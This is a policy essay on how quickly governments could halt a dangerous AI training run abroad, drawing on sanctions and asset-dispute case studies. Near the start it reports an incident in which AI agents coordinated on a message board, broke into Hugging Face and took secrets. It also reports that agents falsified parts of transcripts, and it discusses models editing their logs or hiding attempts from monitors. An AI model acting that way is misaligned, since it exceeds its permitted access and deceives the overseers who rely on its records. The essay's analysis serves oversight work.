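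These times come from OpenAI's own account. METR sent three investigators to its offices, but their remit did not cover the company's response to the incident. Their experience suggests that an outside inquiry can be slow even with the operator's help. They spent six days on site, spread over nearly three weeks, and had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A government that obtained the logs of a foreign cluster would have to consider whether the model had edited them.

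Detection could get much faster. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which AI systems check the models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own judgment of how a new system would have performed in an old incident. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this worked, it would cut the longest delay in the table from weeks to about an hour. But the alert goes to the operator, so a foreign government would learn of it only if the operator passed it on, and an operator that wanted to finish the run would have little reason to do so.

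### How fast could AI research accelerate?

The July break-in took days, without any sudden acceleration in AI research. An intelligence explosion like the one Aschenbrenner describes might leave even less time.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. Better software would produce better automated researchers, which would write better software, without any additional chips. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this loop. They think past returns on research effort are high enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new methods often uses a lot of computing power, but they think developers might find ways around both obstacles.

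*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent yearly progress from chips and software combined, although in this scenario all of it would have to come from software. Both percentages assume that an explosion happens.

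At three times the recent pace of AI progress, the 68-day response in the earlier example would span about 200 days' worth of ordinary progress. At ten times, it would span nearly two years' worth. Sanctions that took as long as before would therefore take effect after AI had advanced much further.

Training runs could also get shorter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that, each year, the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three. The combined gain is 12- to 15-fold a year, or at least 1,700-fold over three years. If software alone delivered that 1,700-fold gain within one year, a capability that took a 90-day run at the start would take about two days halfway through, on the same chips, and less than an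 hour and a half at the end. This assumes that the improvements work equally well at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large runs more than small ones, so run times would probably fall by less.

People close to the work take the possibility seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't independent of the Forethought estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now thinks the explosion is likely to happen in 2027 "after all", according to the title of its November update, which is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). That is a forecast of when the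 explosion would start, and a government could still have either days or months after that to act.

### Is the loop already feeding itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, tried to measure the loop, and found it too weak so far to sustain an acceleration. Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

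If the product is above one, progress speeds up even when nobody adds people or chips. If it is below one, AI still helps with the research, but progress slows unless those other inputs keep growing.

The first quantity compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. The paper assumes both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. For the third quantity, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in effective computing power (2.72 is the base of natural logarithms), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The product therefore exceeds one only if the second quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

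The evidence for the middle quantity is thin. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic more recently estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If that whole gain came over those 16 points, it works out to about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold.

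But the result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. The paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithms, taken across the whole training process, improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and no other changes, the threshold falls from about 15% to about 7%, so a 9% return would be enough. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

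Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that the return will stay at 9%. They think it has been rising, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent jump. They also list reasons a loop could stall even if it started, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or good training data. AI might also become excellent at tasks where a computer can check the answer but remain mediocre at the judgment that major breakthroughs need.

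Even a confident answer would not settle how many days a government has. A single run can produce a dangerous model even if the product is well below one, and a government could still have months with a product above one if each improvement needed another long training run. The economics matters most for estimating how quickly today's response times would go out of date. For any particular run, the time available depends more on when someone notices the danger.

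### A long run with a late warning

Suppose that a training run lasts 90 days and that acting after it ends is too late. A government can then respond only in the days that remain once someone recognises the danger.

The wait between tests of an unfinished model can use up much of the time left to stop a run. If the first dangerous ability became detectable on day 71, a developer testing weekly would see it on day 77, with 13 days left, and one testing fortnightly would see it on day 84, with 6 days left. If officials then took the same 5 days as before to decide and draft an order, the order would have 8 days to take effect in the first case and 1 in the second.

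Sanctions that take 60 days to work, plus 5 for the decision and the order, help in a 90-day run only if someone recognises the danger before day 25. By then the model has had little more than a quarter of its training and may be weaker than models already on sale, so few governments would sanction a friendly state over it.

Danger may also come from a part of the training that outsiders can't easily distinguish from the rest. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that played a smaller part. But OpenAI had trained the first model to be more persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. Developers teach much of this behaviour in post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text and is often shorter. Outsiders could not learn what a model is being taught at this stage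 by counting the chips or watching the electricity meter.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes disagreement about whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau to different assumptions about how AI research works. People with different assumptions may interpret the same new data differently, and it may be hard to detect an extreme scenario in advance or to rule one out. Better monitoring, which Eth and Davidson recommend, would help with noticing warning signs, but it would do less to help a government persuade a host that interprets them differently.

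The July incident is only partly an example of a late warning. The first post on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, during a training run, about 60 days before the first secrets left Hugging Face. That was early enough for even a slow response, but the importance of the signs became clear only later. A METR investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. A more capable model might hide its early attempts better, though the July agents went on for weeks without hiding theirs very well.

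### When the run still has weeks to go

A warning can also come well before the danger. A test might show that a model has part of a dangerous ability, or is improving towards it, while the full ability still needs much more training.

As a rough guide, doubling the computing spent on a model adds about 4.5 points to its score on the capabilities index, according to the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. If the feared ability lies 4.5 points beyond the current checkpoint, the run must continue for as long as it has already lasted, with the same chips and methods. Closing a 3-point gap takes a total of about 1.6 times the computing used so far. If a test finds that gap on day 60, the model reaches the feared level around day 95, which leaves about 35 days to stop the run.

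The same gap found on day 30 leaves only about 18 days, because the score rises faster early in a run. So an earlier sign doesn't always leave more time. But the slope comes from comparing finished models, and a single run may not follow it, especially if post-training adds an ability in one jump. A government couldn't safely plan around 35 days, but it would have some reason to think it had weeks.

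Stopping a run near its end is less promising. On the same slope, the last 10 days of a 90-day run add less than one point, so a model halted on day 80 would be nearly as capable as the finished one. If someone can use the day-80 checkpoint as it is, halting the run then may achieve little, and the deadline for an effective halt would have passed before the run was due to end.

### When someone has copied the checkpoint

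The deadline can be even earlier if someone copies a checkpoint. Someone who copies one on day 80 can finish the run in 10 days on an equally large cluster, or in about 40 days on one a quarter of the size. Cutting the power to the original site would then stop only one of the two runs.

At 10 gigabits per second, a fast but ordinary connection for a data centre, a full checkpoint of 14 terabytes can be copied out of the building in about three hours, and the weights alone in under half an hour. If the host wants to keep the model, the time to harm may therefore end when the copy is complete, even if training has weeks left. If a government gives a week's notice of its demand, the host can use that week to make copies.

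OpenAI's clean-up shows how hard it can be to find every copy, even for a company searching its own systems with nobody working against it. Responders began stopping the tests within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved and had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the first stop order, staff found one more checkpoint from the same family still in light use and shut it down.

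Finding copies of the model would be much harder for an inspector at a foreign site, especially if the host wanted to hide them. Stopping the original run would still help if the holder of a copy had few chips, because the holder would take longer to finish the training and could run fewer instances of the model. That would give the slower tools more time to work, but how much more would depend on a second cluster that the government might not have found.

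## How long do sanctions, licence revocations and pressure on firms take to work?

In the earlier example of a ten-day crisis, sanctions were assumed to take 60 days to work. Past cases range from the same day to never, partly because people mean different things by "work". It helps to separate three periods. Decision time runs from the provocation until a government or firm issues an order. Compliance time runs from the order until the companies it binds have cut off the target. Time to effect also runs from the order, but ends only when the target's own activity stops or shrinks, which can be a year later even if a supplier complies within an hour.

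### ZTE stopped within 24 days

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, is the usual example of how severe American export penalties can be. In 2017 it admitted 380 violations, including illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea, and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion and a seven-year denial order, which forbids anyone to send a company items covered by US export rules. BIS suspended the order on condition that ZTE commit no further violations.

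The dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. ZTE had claimed in two letters that it had punished the employees responsible, and on 2 February 2018 BIS asked for details. On 6 March ZTE's lawyers admitted that the letters contained false statements. All but one of the employees had received their bonuses, and the reprimands went out only after BIS asked. On 13 March BIS gave notice that it might activate the ban. ZTE asked for time to finish an internal investigation, but BIS refused, and the ban took effect on 15 April.

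The decision therefore took 72 days from the first question and 40 from the admission. Even that pace depended on BIS already having a signed agreement that specified the punishment. ZTE had been misleading federal agents about its Iranian business since at least August 2014.

The order halted ZTE's major operations within weeks. American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in its products, according to JD Supra, including Qualcomm's processors and Corning's glass, and ZTE couldn't sell phones without them. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities "have ceased". They had probably ceased well before that, because Reuters' *China's ZTE posts 1.1 billion first-half loss* (2018) reports a three-month stoppage and the ban lasted only 89 days.

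ZTE took longer to settle than to shut down. It accepted a new settlement on 8 June, 54 days after the ban. ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement and Resumption of Trading* (2018) lists the terms, which included $1 billion in cash, $400 million in escrow, new boards of directors and the dismissal of its senior leadership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July, after the money had arrived.

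Those 54 days are close to the invented 60, but ZTE was about as vulnerable as a target can be. It had told BIS that a ban would "effectively destroy the Company", and it still took that long to reach terms. The US government also wavered. On day 28, President Trump announced that he and China's president were working to get ZTE back into business and that the Commerce Department had instructions to "get it done".

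The ban stopped ZTE from making and selling equipment. Phone networks that had already installed its equipment kept carrying calls.

### Huawei had a stockpile

A year later, on 16 May 2019, BIS took a similar step against Huawei, a much larger Chinese company, by adding it to the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to send Huawei items covered by US export rules. By 20 May, according to press reports, Google and several American chipmakers had begun to cut Huawei off.

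Some of this was soon reversed. On 20 May 2019 the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence so that firms could keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones, and it renewed that licence repeatedly until August 2020. In June 2019 the memory-chip maker Micron resumed some shipments after its lawyers concluded that certain products made abroad fell outside the rules. Huawei was also stockpiling, and its inventories grew by 73% during 2019, to about 167 billion yuan.

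Huawei's revenue rose 19% in 2019, the year BIS put the company on the Entity List, and another 4% in 2020. It first fell in the quarter that began in October 2020, about 500 days after the listing. The listing was only part of the cause, because in May 2020 BIS had extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips.

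BIS let the factories deliver chips already in production until 14 September, so the second measure allowed 122 days for compliance. Huawei's revenue fell 11% in the following quarter and 29% in 2021, though some of the 2021 fall came from the sale of its Honor phone business. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By then the restrictions had been hurting the company for nearly three years, and it had used the time to find another supplier.

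### The freeze of Russia's reserves

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. On Saturday the United States, the European Commission and several allies announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. The legal orders followed on Monday, and the US Treasury issued its own before American markets opened. The orders made about $300 billion unusable, nearly half of the bank's reserves.

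The decision to sanction Russia's central bank took four days, and the other two stages took less than one. A central bank's dollars and euros are mostly entries in the books of foreign institutions, so it loses the use of them as soon as those institutions refuse its instructions. Russia's central bank kept control of its Chinese currency and the gold in its vaults in Russia.

The freeze on Russia's central bank reserves achieved much less than people hoped. It immediately stopped Russia from using the frozen reserves, but it had no visible effect on the fighting, which went on for years. The rouble lost up to 30% of its value on the Monday, and the central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20%. By early April the rouble was back at about its pre-invasion level, helped by capital controls and by Russia's continuing income from oil and gas.

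A government that freezes the foreign accounts of a cluster's owner should likewise expect the money to stop moving that day, but the run to continue for as long as the owner can pay for electricity and staff at home.

### The letters to Nvidia

BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to one company. These "is informed" letters are rare, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022). On 26 August 2022 BIS sent one to Nvidia, which immediately needed a licence to export its leading AI chip, the A100, or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia.

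Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) quotes filings in which Nvidia warned that it might be unable to finish developing the H100 on time or to support existing A100 customers. Within six days BIS had relaxed the restrictions, letting Nvidia continue the exports it needed to develop the H100, support American customers until March 2023, and run its Hong Kong logistics centre until September 2023.

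The letter blocked A100 exports to China the day it reached Nvidia. By early November, about ten weeks later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips. BIS took another 11 months to restrict the A800.

The second letter, on 9 April 2025, covered the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the existing limits. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s before the quarter ended on 27 April, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. The letter did not affect the $4.6 billion worth it had already sold in the previous ten weeks. At roughly $12,000 each, a commonly reported price, that is over 380,000 chips.

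The Institute for Progress, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, wrote that Tencent had already installed some H20s in a training facility, and that this was "very likely in breach of existing controls". If that is right, the older rules on how buyers could use the chips had not stopped the facility either. In July, 96 days after the letter, Nvidia said the government had promised to license H20 sales again.

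High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, is a better-documented example of what happens at an installed cluster. It had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 letter. The cluster was still in use in August 2024, two years after BIS cut off the supply, when High-Flyer's engineers published a description of it.

### When a technology firm cuts off a customer

In 2025 Microsoft cut off two foreign customers, and neither case went the way one might expect.

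The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, the mostly Russian-owned operator of India's third-largest refinery, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft, though American, applied the EU measures and cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to company data. Business Recorder's report implies that this happened on Tuesday 22 July, while Rediff (2025) says Monday 28 July. The earlier date seems more likely, because the Delhi High Court was already issuing notice on Nayara's petition on the 28th. Microsoft therefore probably took 4 days to comply, and at most 10.

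Microsoft restored the services on the morning of 30 July, before the court took up the case. At the time, it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara had meanwhile arranged for its staff to communicate through Rediff, the Indian internet company that also reported the later date.

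The refinery did cut its output in July, from over 100% of capacity to as little as 70%, as The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft Halts All Services to Nayara Refinery Amid EU Sanctions* reports. But Hydrocarbon Processing attributes the cut to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts and to a shortage of fuel storage. A refinery can run for a while without Outlook, but it has to slow down if nobody collects the fuel and its storage fills up.

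The other customer was Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025) dates the cut-off to 25 September, 50 days after the article.

The calls were probably gone by then. According to the Guardian text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved them out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article. The Guardian put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, more than 500 times the size of the 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example. Any public dispute about a training run would give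 its owner a similar warning, and the owner would have far less data to move.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained to staff why the company had moved slowly. Microsoft had promised not to read its customers' content, so its investigators worked from the company's own accounts and correspondence, and the Guardian's sources knew things the investigators couldn't look up. An American cloud company that rents chips to outside customers in the Gulf may know just as little about what those customers are training. Even if it were willing to stop a dangerous training run, it might need someone else to identify the run.

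### The times side by side

All figures in the table are days. The last two columns count from the order.

| Measure and date of order | Deciding | Firms comply | Target's activity shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE denial order, 15 April 2018 | 72, from BIS's first question | a few at most | 24 at most |
| Huawei on the Entity List, 16 May 2019 | 108, from the unsealing of criminal charges | about 4, then partly reversed | about 500 |
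| Huawei's foreign-made chips, 15 May 2020 | 365, from the listing | 122 | about 140 |
| Russian reserves, 28 February 2022 | 4, from the invasion | 0 | 0 for the reserves; the war continued |
| Nvidia's A100 and H100, 26 August 2022 | not public | 0 | still running two years later (High-Flyer's cluster) |
| Nvidia's H20, 9 April 2025 | about 70, from the first press reports | 0 | no known effect on installed chips |
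| EU sanctions on Nayara, 18 July 2025 | 38, from the proposal of the sanctions package | 4 to 10 (Microsoft) | 13 at most, to about 70% of capacity |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 25 September 2025 | 50, from the Guardian's article | 0 | too late; the data had probably moved |

The compliance column shows that companies stopped surprisingly quickly, within days and often the same day, except where BIS gave them longer. Banks and chipmakers have large legal departments and a lot to lose, and they tend to stop first and ask for exceptions afterwards.

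The last column varies far more, and one hypothesis is that it depends on what the target already has. A measure should be fast if the target needs a continuing service, or an asset that sits within reach of the government imposing the measure. It should be slow if the target already holds what it needs. Most of this fits a rough formula:

time to effect ≈ time for firms to comply + (stock held ÷ rate of use)

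ZTE ran out of American parts within about three weeks. Huawei's stock lasted much longer, partly because it kept finding legal ways to refill it. Russia's central bank lost access to its frozen reserves immediately in 2022 because they were held abroad. That spring, Western leasing companies struggled to recover aircraft they owned because the planes were already in Russia. Computing doesn't use up the chips in an installed cluster, so in a crisis that lasts weeks, its operator effectively can't run out of them.

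The hypothesis needs two qualifications, however. Nayara depended on Microsoft's services every day, but losing them didn't stop its refinery. A measure therefore works quickly only if it cuts off a service that the activity can't continue without and that the target can't replace in time. The target also must not see the order coming. Unit 8200 depended on storage in the Netherlands, within reach of anyone with authority over Microsoft, but the cut-off failed because the unit had time to move its data.

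Advance warning doesn't always protect a firm. ZTE had 33 days between the notice and the ban, but the time doesn't seem to have helped it much, because replacing a quarter of a phone's components takes longer than moving files.

Eight cases can't prove much, and because these are famous ones, sanctions that quietly achieved nothing are less likely to be among them. More importantly, none of the targets was trying to finish something within a few weeks. ZTE, for example, wanted to be in business the following year. A host state that believed three more weeks would give it a decisive AI system might accept 89 days as bad as ZTE's to get it.

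### Deciding takes longer than obeying

In all seven cases with a known starting point, the decision took longer than compliance, usually much longer. The median decision took about 70 days, but that figure is uncertain because the starting points are debatable. The Huawei decision, for example, could be counted from years earlier, when American officials first suspected the company, or from the day in May 2019 when trade talks with China broke down and the politics changed.

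Some of the delay comes from disagreements between departments. In January 2020 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have tightened the Huawei rules, after the Pentagon objected that American chipmakers would lose income they needed for research. Senior officials settled on a different version in late March, and BIS published it 50 days later. An order against a cluster with eight large American companies on its approved list would invite the same dispute over the cost to American industry.

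Getting allies to agree adds more time. For weeks, Slovakia held up the EU sanctions package that named Nayara because of a separate plan to phase out Russian gas. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, it needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which also make them. Counting from the American restrictions, the three governments reached an understanding after 112 days, Japan's rules took effect after 289 days, and the Dutch rules took effect after 329. Without allies, an American order to freeze Russia's reserves would have caught very little, because European institutions held about two-thirds of the frozen money and American ones only a few billion dollars' worth.

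Yet the same governments agreed on the reserve freeze in four days. They had spent months drafting other sanctions in case Russia invaded, and a war leaves less doubt that something is wrong. Even so, according to press accounts, US Treasury secretary Janet Yellen was still going over the details that weekend when Mario Draghi, Italy's prime minister and a former central banker, phoned her. Governments might decide as quickly about a dangerous training run if the danger were as obvious as an invasion. The summer's incidents at OpenAI, where staff found the agents' message board and let the test continue, suggest that it often won't be.

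### Is "weeks or months" right?

The timing argument's second premise was that licence revocations and sanctions take weeks or months to work. Governments do take about that long to decide in ordinary times, but they decide faster in an emergency they have prepared for. Firms are clearly faster than the premise assumes, and usually obey within days.

ZTE's 54 days are the only clear figure here for how long pressure takes to change a target's mind, and they support the premise that it takes "weeks or months". Huawei and Russia never gave in. The estimate is too optimistic for machines already on site, because revoking a licence may never stop them by itself.

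With real numbers in the inequality, the total time depends heavily on the lever. Using the earlier 3 days for detection, a ZTE-style case takes 3 + 40 + 24 = 67 days, almost the same as the invented 68. A case like the reserve freeze takes 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 days, which is 3 days inside the ten-day deadline. But the faster lever works only if the run can't continue without something that Americans or their allies hold.

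### What an installed cluster still needs from America

The chips can keep computing without a licence, and the electricity is local. Nvidia's drivers and basic programming tools, once installed, generally run without contacting Nvidia. If the owner runs the cluster with its own staff and from its own control room, training could therefore continue the day after the owner lost every American permission.

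Other clusters are more exposed. If engineers log in through an American identity service, the provider can lock them out within minutes, much as Nayara's staff lost their email. American companies can also cut off access to training data on American servers or to a job scheduler running in their cloud. Key staff may work for an American firm, which would have to tell them to stop work. In each case, as with the Russian reserves, someone outside the country can refuse to cooperate. But as with Nayara's email, the refusal does little if the owner can switch to local accounts before the run suffers, and an owner who expected a confrontation would have switched beforehand.

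Support and spare parts fall somewhere between the two. The ZTE order banned both new shipments and the servicing of American items ZTE already had, including installation, maintenance, repair, modification and testing. A similar order against G42 would force American engineers to stop repairs that day. The cluster would then shrink gradually, at a speed that depends on its stock of spares and how often its machines fail. The spares would work like ZTE's stock of components, except that each failed part would remove a small share of the cluster instead of halting a whole product line.

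BIS might also struggle to find a suitable legal basis quickly. The provision behind the 2022 Nvidia letter concerns military uses and users in six countries, none of them in the Gulf, so BIS would need a different one for Abu Dhabi. It can issue a temporary denial order without hearing from the target first, but only to prevent an imminent violation of the export rules, and training a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. The president has broader emergency powers to block a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Those measures can take effect the same day, but using them against a partner that hosts American forces would be a much bigger political decision than sending a letter to Nvidia.

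An order to an American operator to stop a job avoids most of these problems, though nobody has tried one on a frontier run. For G42's own share of the chips, the ZTE case suggests a way for BIS to decide faster. BIS was able to ban ZTE 40 days after its admission because the company had already agreed to the penalty. When G42's temporary place on the approved list comes up for renewal, BIS could ask for a similar suspended order in return, with a refusal to pause a run as one of the triggers. That might cut the decision time to a day or two. The order would still cut off only parts, updates and engineers, unless G42 also agreed to give someone outside the UAE a working way to stop its jobs.

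## What happens when one party holds the legal rights and another holds the asset?

The timing argument also assumes that whoever physically holds a site can act at once, whatever the law says. No state has openly seized a frontier cluster, but three recent disputes left one side with the legal rights and the other with the asset. They were over airliners in Russia, a chip-design company in Shenzhen, and a chipmaker with its headquarters in the Netherlands and its main packaging plant in China. Court rulings and company filings give dates for most of the important steps.

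### Airliners in Russia

In February 2022, Russian airlines were flying hundreds of planes leased from Western companies. Sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine forced the owners to end the leases. The fullest account with dates is *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), an English High Court judgment on claims by several owners against their insurers. AerCap, an Irish-based leasing company, had by far the most planes in the case.

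| 2022 | Owners and Western governments | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 February | The US and EU restrict aircraft leasing; the EU gives existing leases until 28 March. AerCap asks airlines to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland | Invades Ukraine; the transport ministry meets the airlines |
| 2–4 March | AerCap and others start terminating leases | Officials demand reports of every request from an owner, then urge airlines to re-register foreign planes in Russia |
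| 5 March | AerCap ends more leases | The aviation authority advises airlines to stop flying abroad within three days, because foreign states might detain the planes |
| 10 March | AerCap is still sending termination notices | A ban on exporting aircraft takes effect |
| 12–14 March | Bermuda suspends the airworthiness certificates of planes on its register that operate in Russia | President Putin signs a law that lets Russia certify foreign-leased planes itself |
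| 22 March | Owners are still demanding their planes | The transport minister says Russia has re-registered almost 800 |

The owners acted quickly. AerCap made its first request two days after the invasion, the same day Western governments announced the freeze of Russia's reserves. But the airlines also had to consider a warning from Russia's prosecutor general, reported on 27 February, that helping a foreign organisation against the country's security could be treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Russia then closed the border to departing planes with 18 days of the EU's grace period left.

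Most of the planes were already at Russian airports with Russian crews, so Russia had possession without having to act. It made this official with an export ban 14 days after the invasion, and the owners saved some planes in that time. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, first put Russia's losses at 78 aircraft and a year later at 75, and said the owners had wanted 595. If his figures count the same planes, the owners recovered about one in eight. About a quarter of the planes Russia lost had been abroad for maintenance.

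Even when a plane was abroad, its owner needed someone at the airport who was willing to hold it. AerCap tried to stop two planes in the Dominican Republic, but both flew off. One later went to Egypt, and AerCap recovered it. A Dubai Aerospace Enterprise plane flew to Hong Kong on 8 March and was back in Russia on the day the export ban began.

The airlines' next problem was spare parts, since Western manufacturers could no longer supply or service the fleet. A Russian government plan from June 2022 forecast that at least 70% of the foreign planes would still be working at the end of 2025. The fleet as a whole seems to have held up at least that well. Dagens' *Russia’s Passenger Aircraft Fleet Faces Severe Shortages* gives a second-hand figure of 1,088 airworthy aircraft in 2025, about 80% of the 1,367 that Savelyev counted in 2022. In June 2025 most of the planes in the court case were still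 in Russia and carrying passengers, according to the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

The strain is greatest among the largest jets. Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper's count that fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 wide-body Boeings and Airbuses were in use in February 2026. It also reports that safety violations, including faked maintenance, had grounded more than 480 aircraft between 2023 and 2025. Many of those groundings must have been temporary if the 2025 figure is right.

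More than four years without official parts have worn down Russia's fleet, but its airlines have kept flying, partly by smuggling parts. RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* (2026) describes a complex network of companies that gets parts past the sanctions, as well as old jets returning from storage. By October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam for planes (Euronews, *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart*, 2026). A month later its transport ministry proposed letting airlines keep flying the leased aircraft until the end of 2028 (Meduza, *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned*, 2026).

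The owners got money instead of their planes. AerCap received $1.3 billion in 2023 from settlements with Russian airlines and an insurer, then won its insurance case in London in June 2025. The insurers had disputed whether the airlines or the Russian state had taken the planes, because different policies covered each. In its summary of *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the High Court explains that the owners lost the planes on 10 March 2022 because of the export ban, so the insurers covering war risks had to pay. By February 2026 AerCap had recovered $3.0 billion, more than its initial estimate of the loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss* (2026).

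The court's finding about the cause matters for clusters because a local operator may have little choice once its government takes a side. Tatiana Fileva, a shareholder in the private airline S7, told Forbes' Russian edition that the government decided which planes could leave. S7 eventually returned two Boeing 737 MAX jets, but it took eight months, and Russia had already barred that model from flying.

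### A company seal in Shenzhen

In the second case, possession meant holding a company stamp. Arm, a British company owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, designs the processors in most smartphones, and a joint venture called Arm China licenses those designs to Chinese customers. In June 2020 the venture's board voted to dismiss its chairman and chief executive, Allen Wu, but he refused to leave.

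In China, a company's official seal, or chop, gives a document much the same force as an authorised signature. Wu kept the seal, and the government's company register still listed him as legal representative. The board could announce new managers, but those managers couldn't act for the company, so from the first days Wu was able to carry on as before.

He carried on for about 23 months. On 28 April 2022, Arm China filed a change of registration with Shenzhen's market regulator. The city recognised Liu Renchen as the new legal representative and issued a new licence and seal, according to the South China Morning Post. Arm, SoftBank and the Chinese investor Hopu announced the next day that they had resolved the dispute (Arm, 2022).

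Wu denied that the board had ever fired him and called the new appointments invalid (Li, 2022, *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On*). Arm China's WeChat account, apparently still run by his supporters, published a letter backing him that it said more than 430 employees had signed (Goh and Lee, 2022). But the new seal made the old one useless, along with most of what Wu had held.

Unlike the aircraft owners, Arm China's legal owners recovered control of the whole asset. They had much the same legal case in 2020 as in 2022, so the law alone doesn't explain the delay. They regained control when a local government office accepted the registration of their new representative. Eric Chen, one of the two new chief executives, had been leading SoftBank's negotiations with the Chinese government, which suggests that the office did not treat the registration as routine. SoftBank also had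 a new reason to hurry. Its sale of Arm to Nvidia had collapsed in February 2022, and it now planned to list Arm on the stock market. ITPro's *Arm finally ousts China CEO to clear way for IPO* notes that Arm China would have to complete an audit for the listing.

### Nexperia's divided factories

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, also ran Nexperia. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took control of Nexperia's major decisions under a Cold War-era law. The minister feared that critical knowledge and production facilities would leave Europe, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang as chief executive and temporarily moved Wingtech's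 shares in Nexperia to an administrator.

The Dutch side now had legal control of the whole company. But Nexperia sent the wafers it made in Europe, discs that each hold thousands of chips, to a plant in Dongguan, China, to be cut, packaged and tested. About 70% of its shipments came from that plant, according to the head of the Chinese unit, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). On 4 October, four days after the Dutch order, China's commerce ministry blocked exports from the plant. Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

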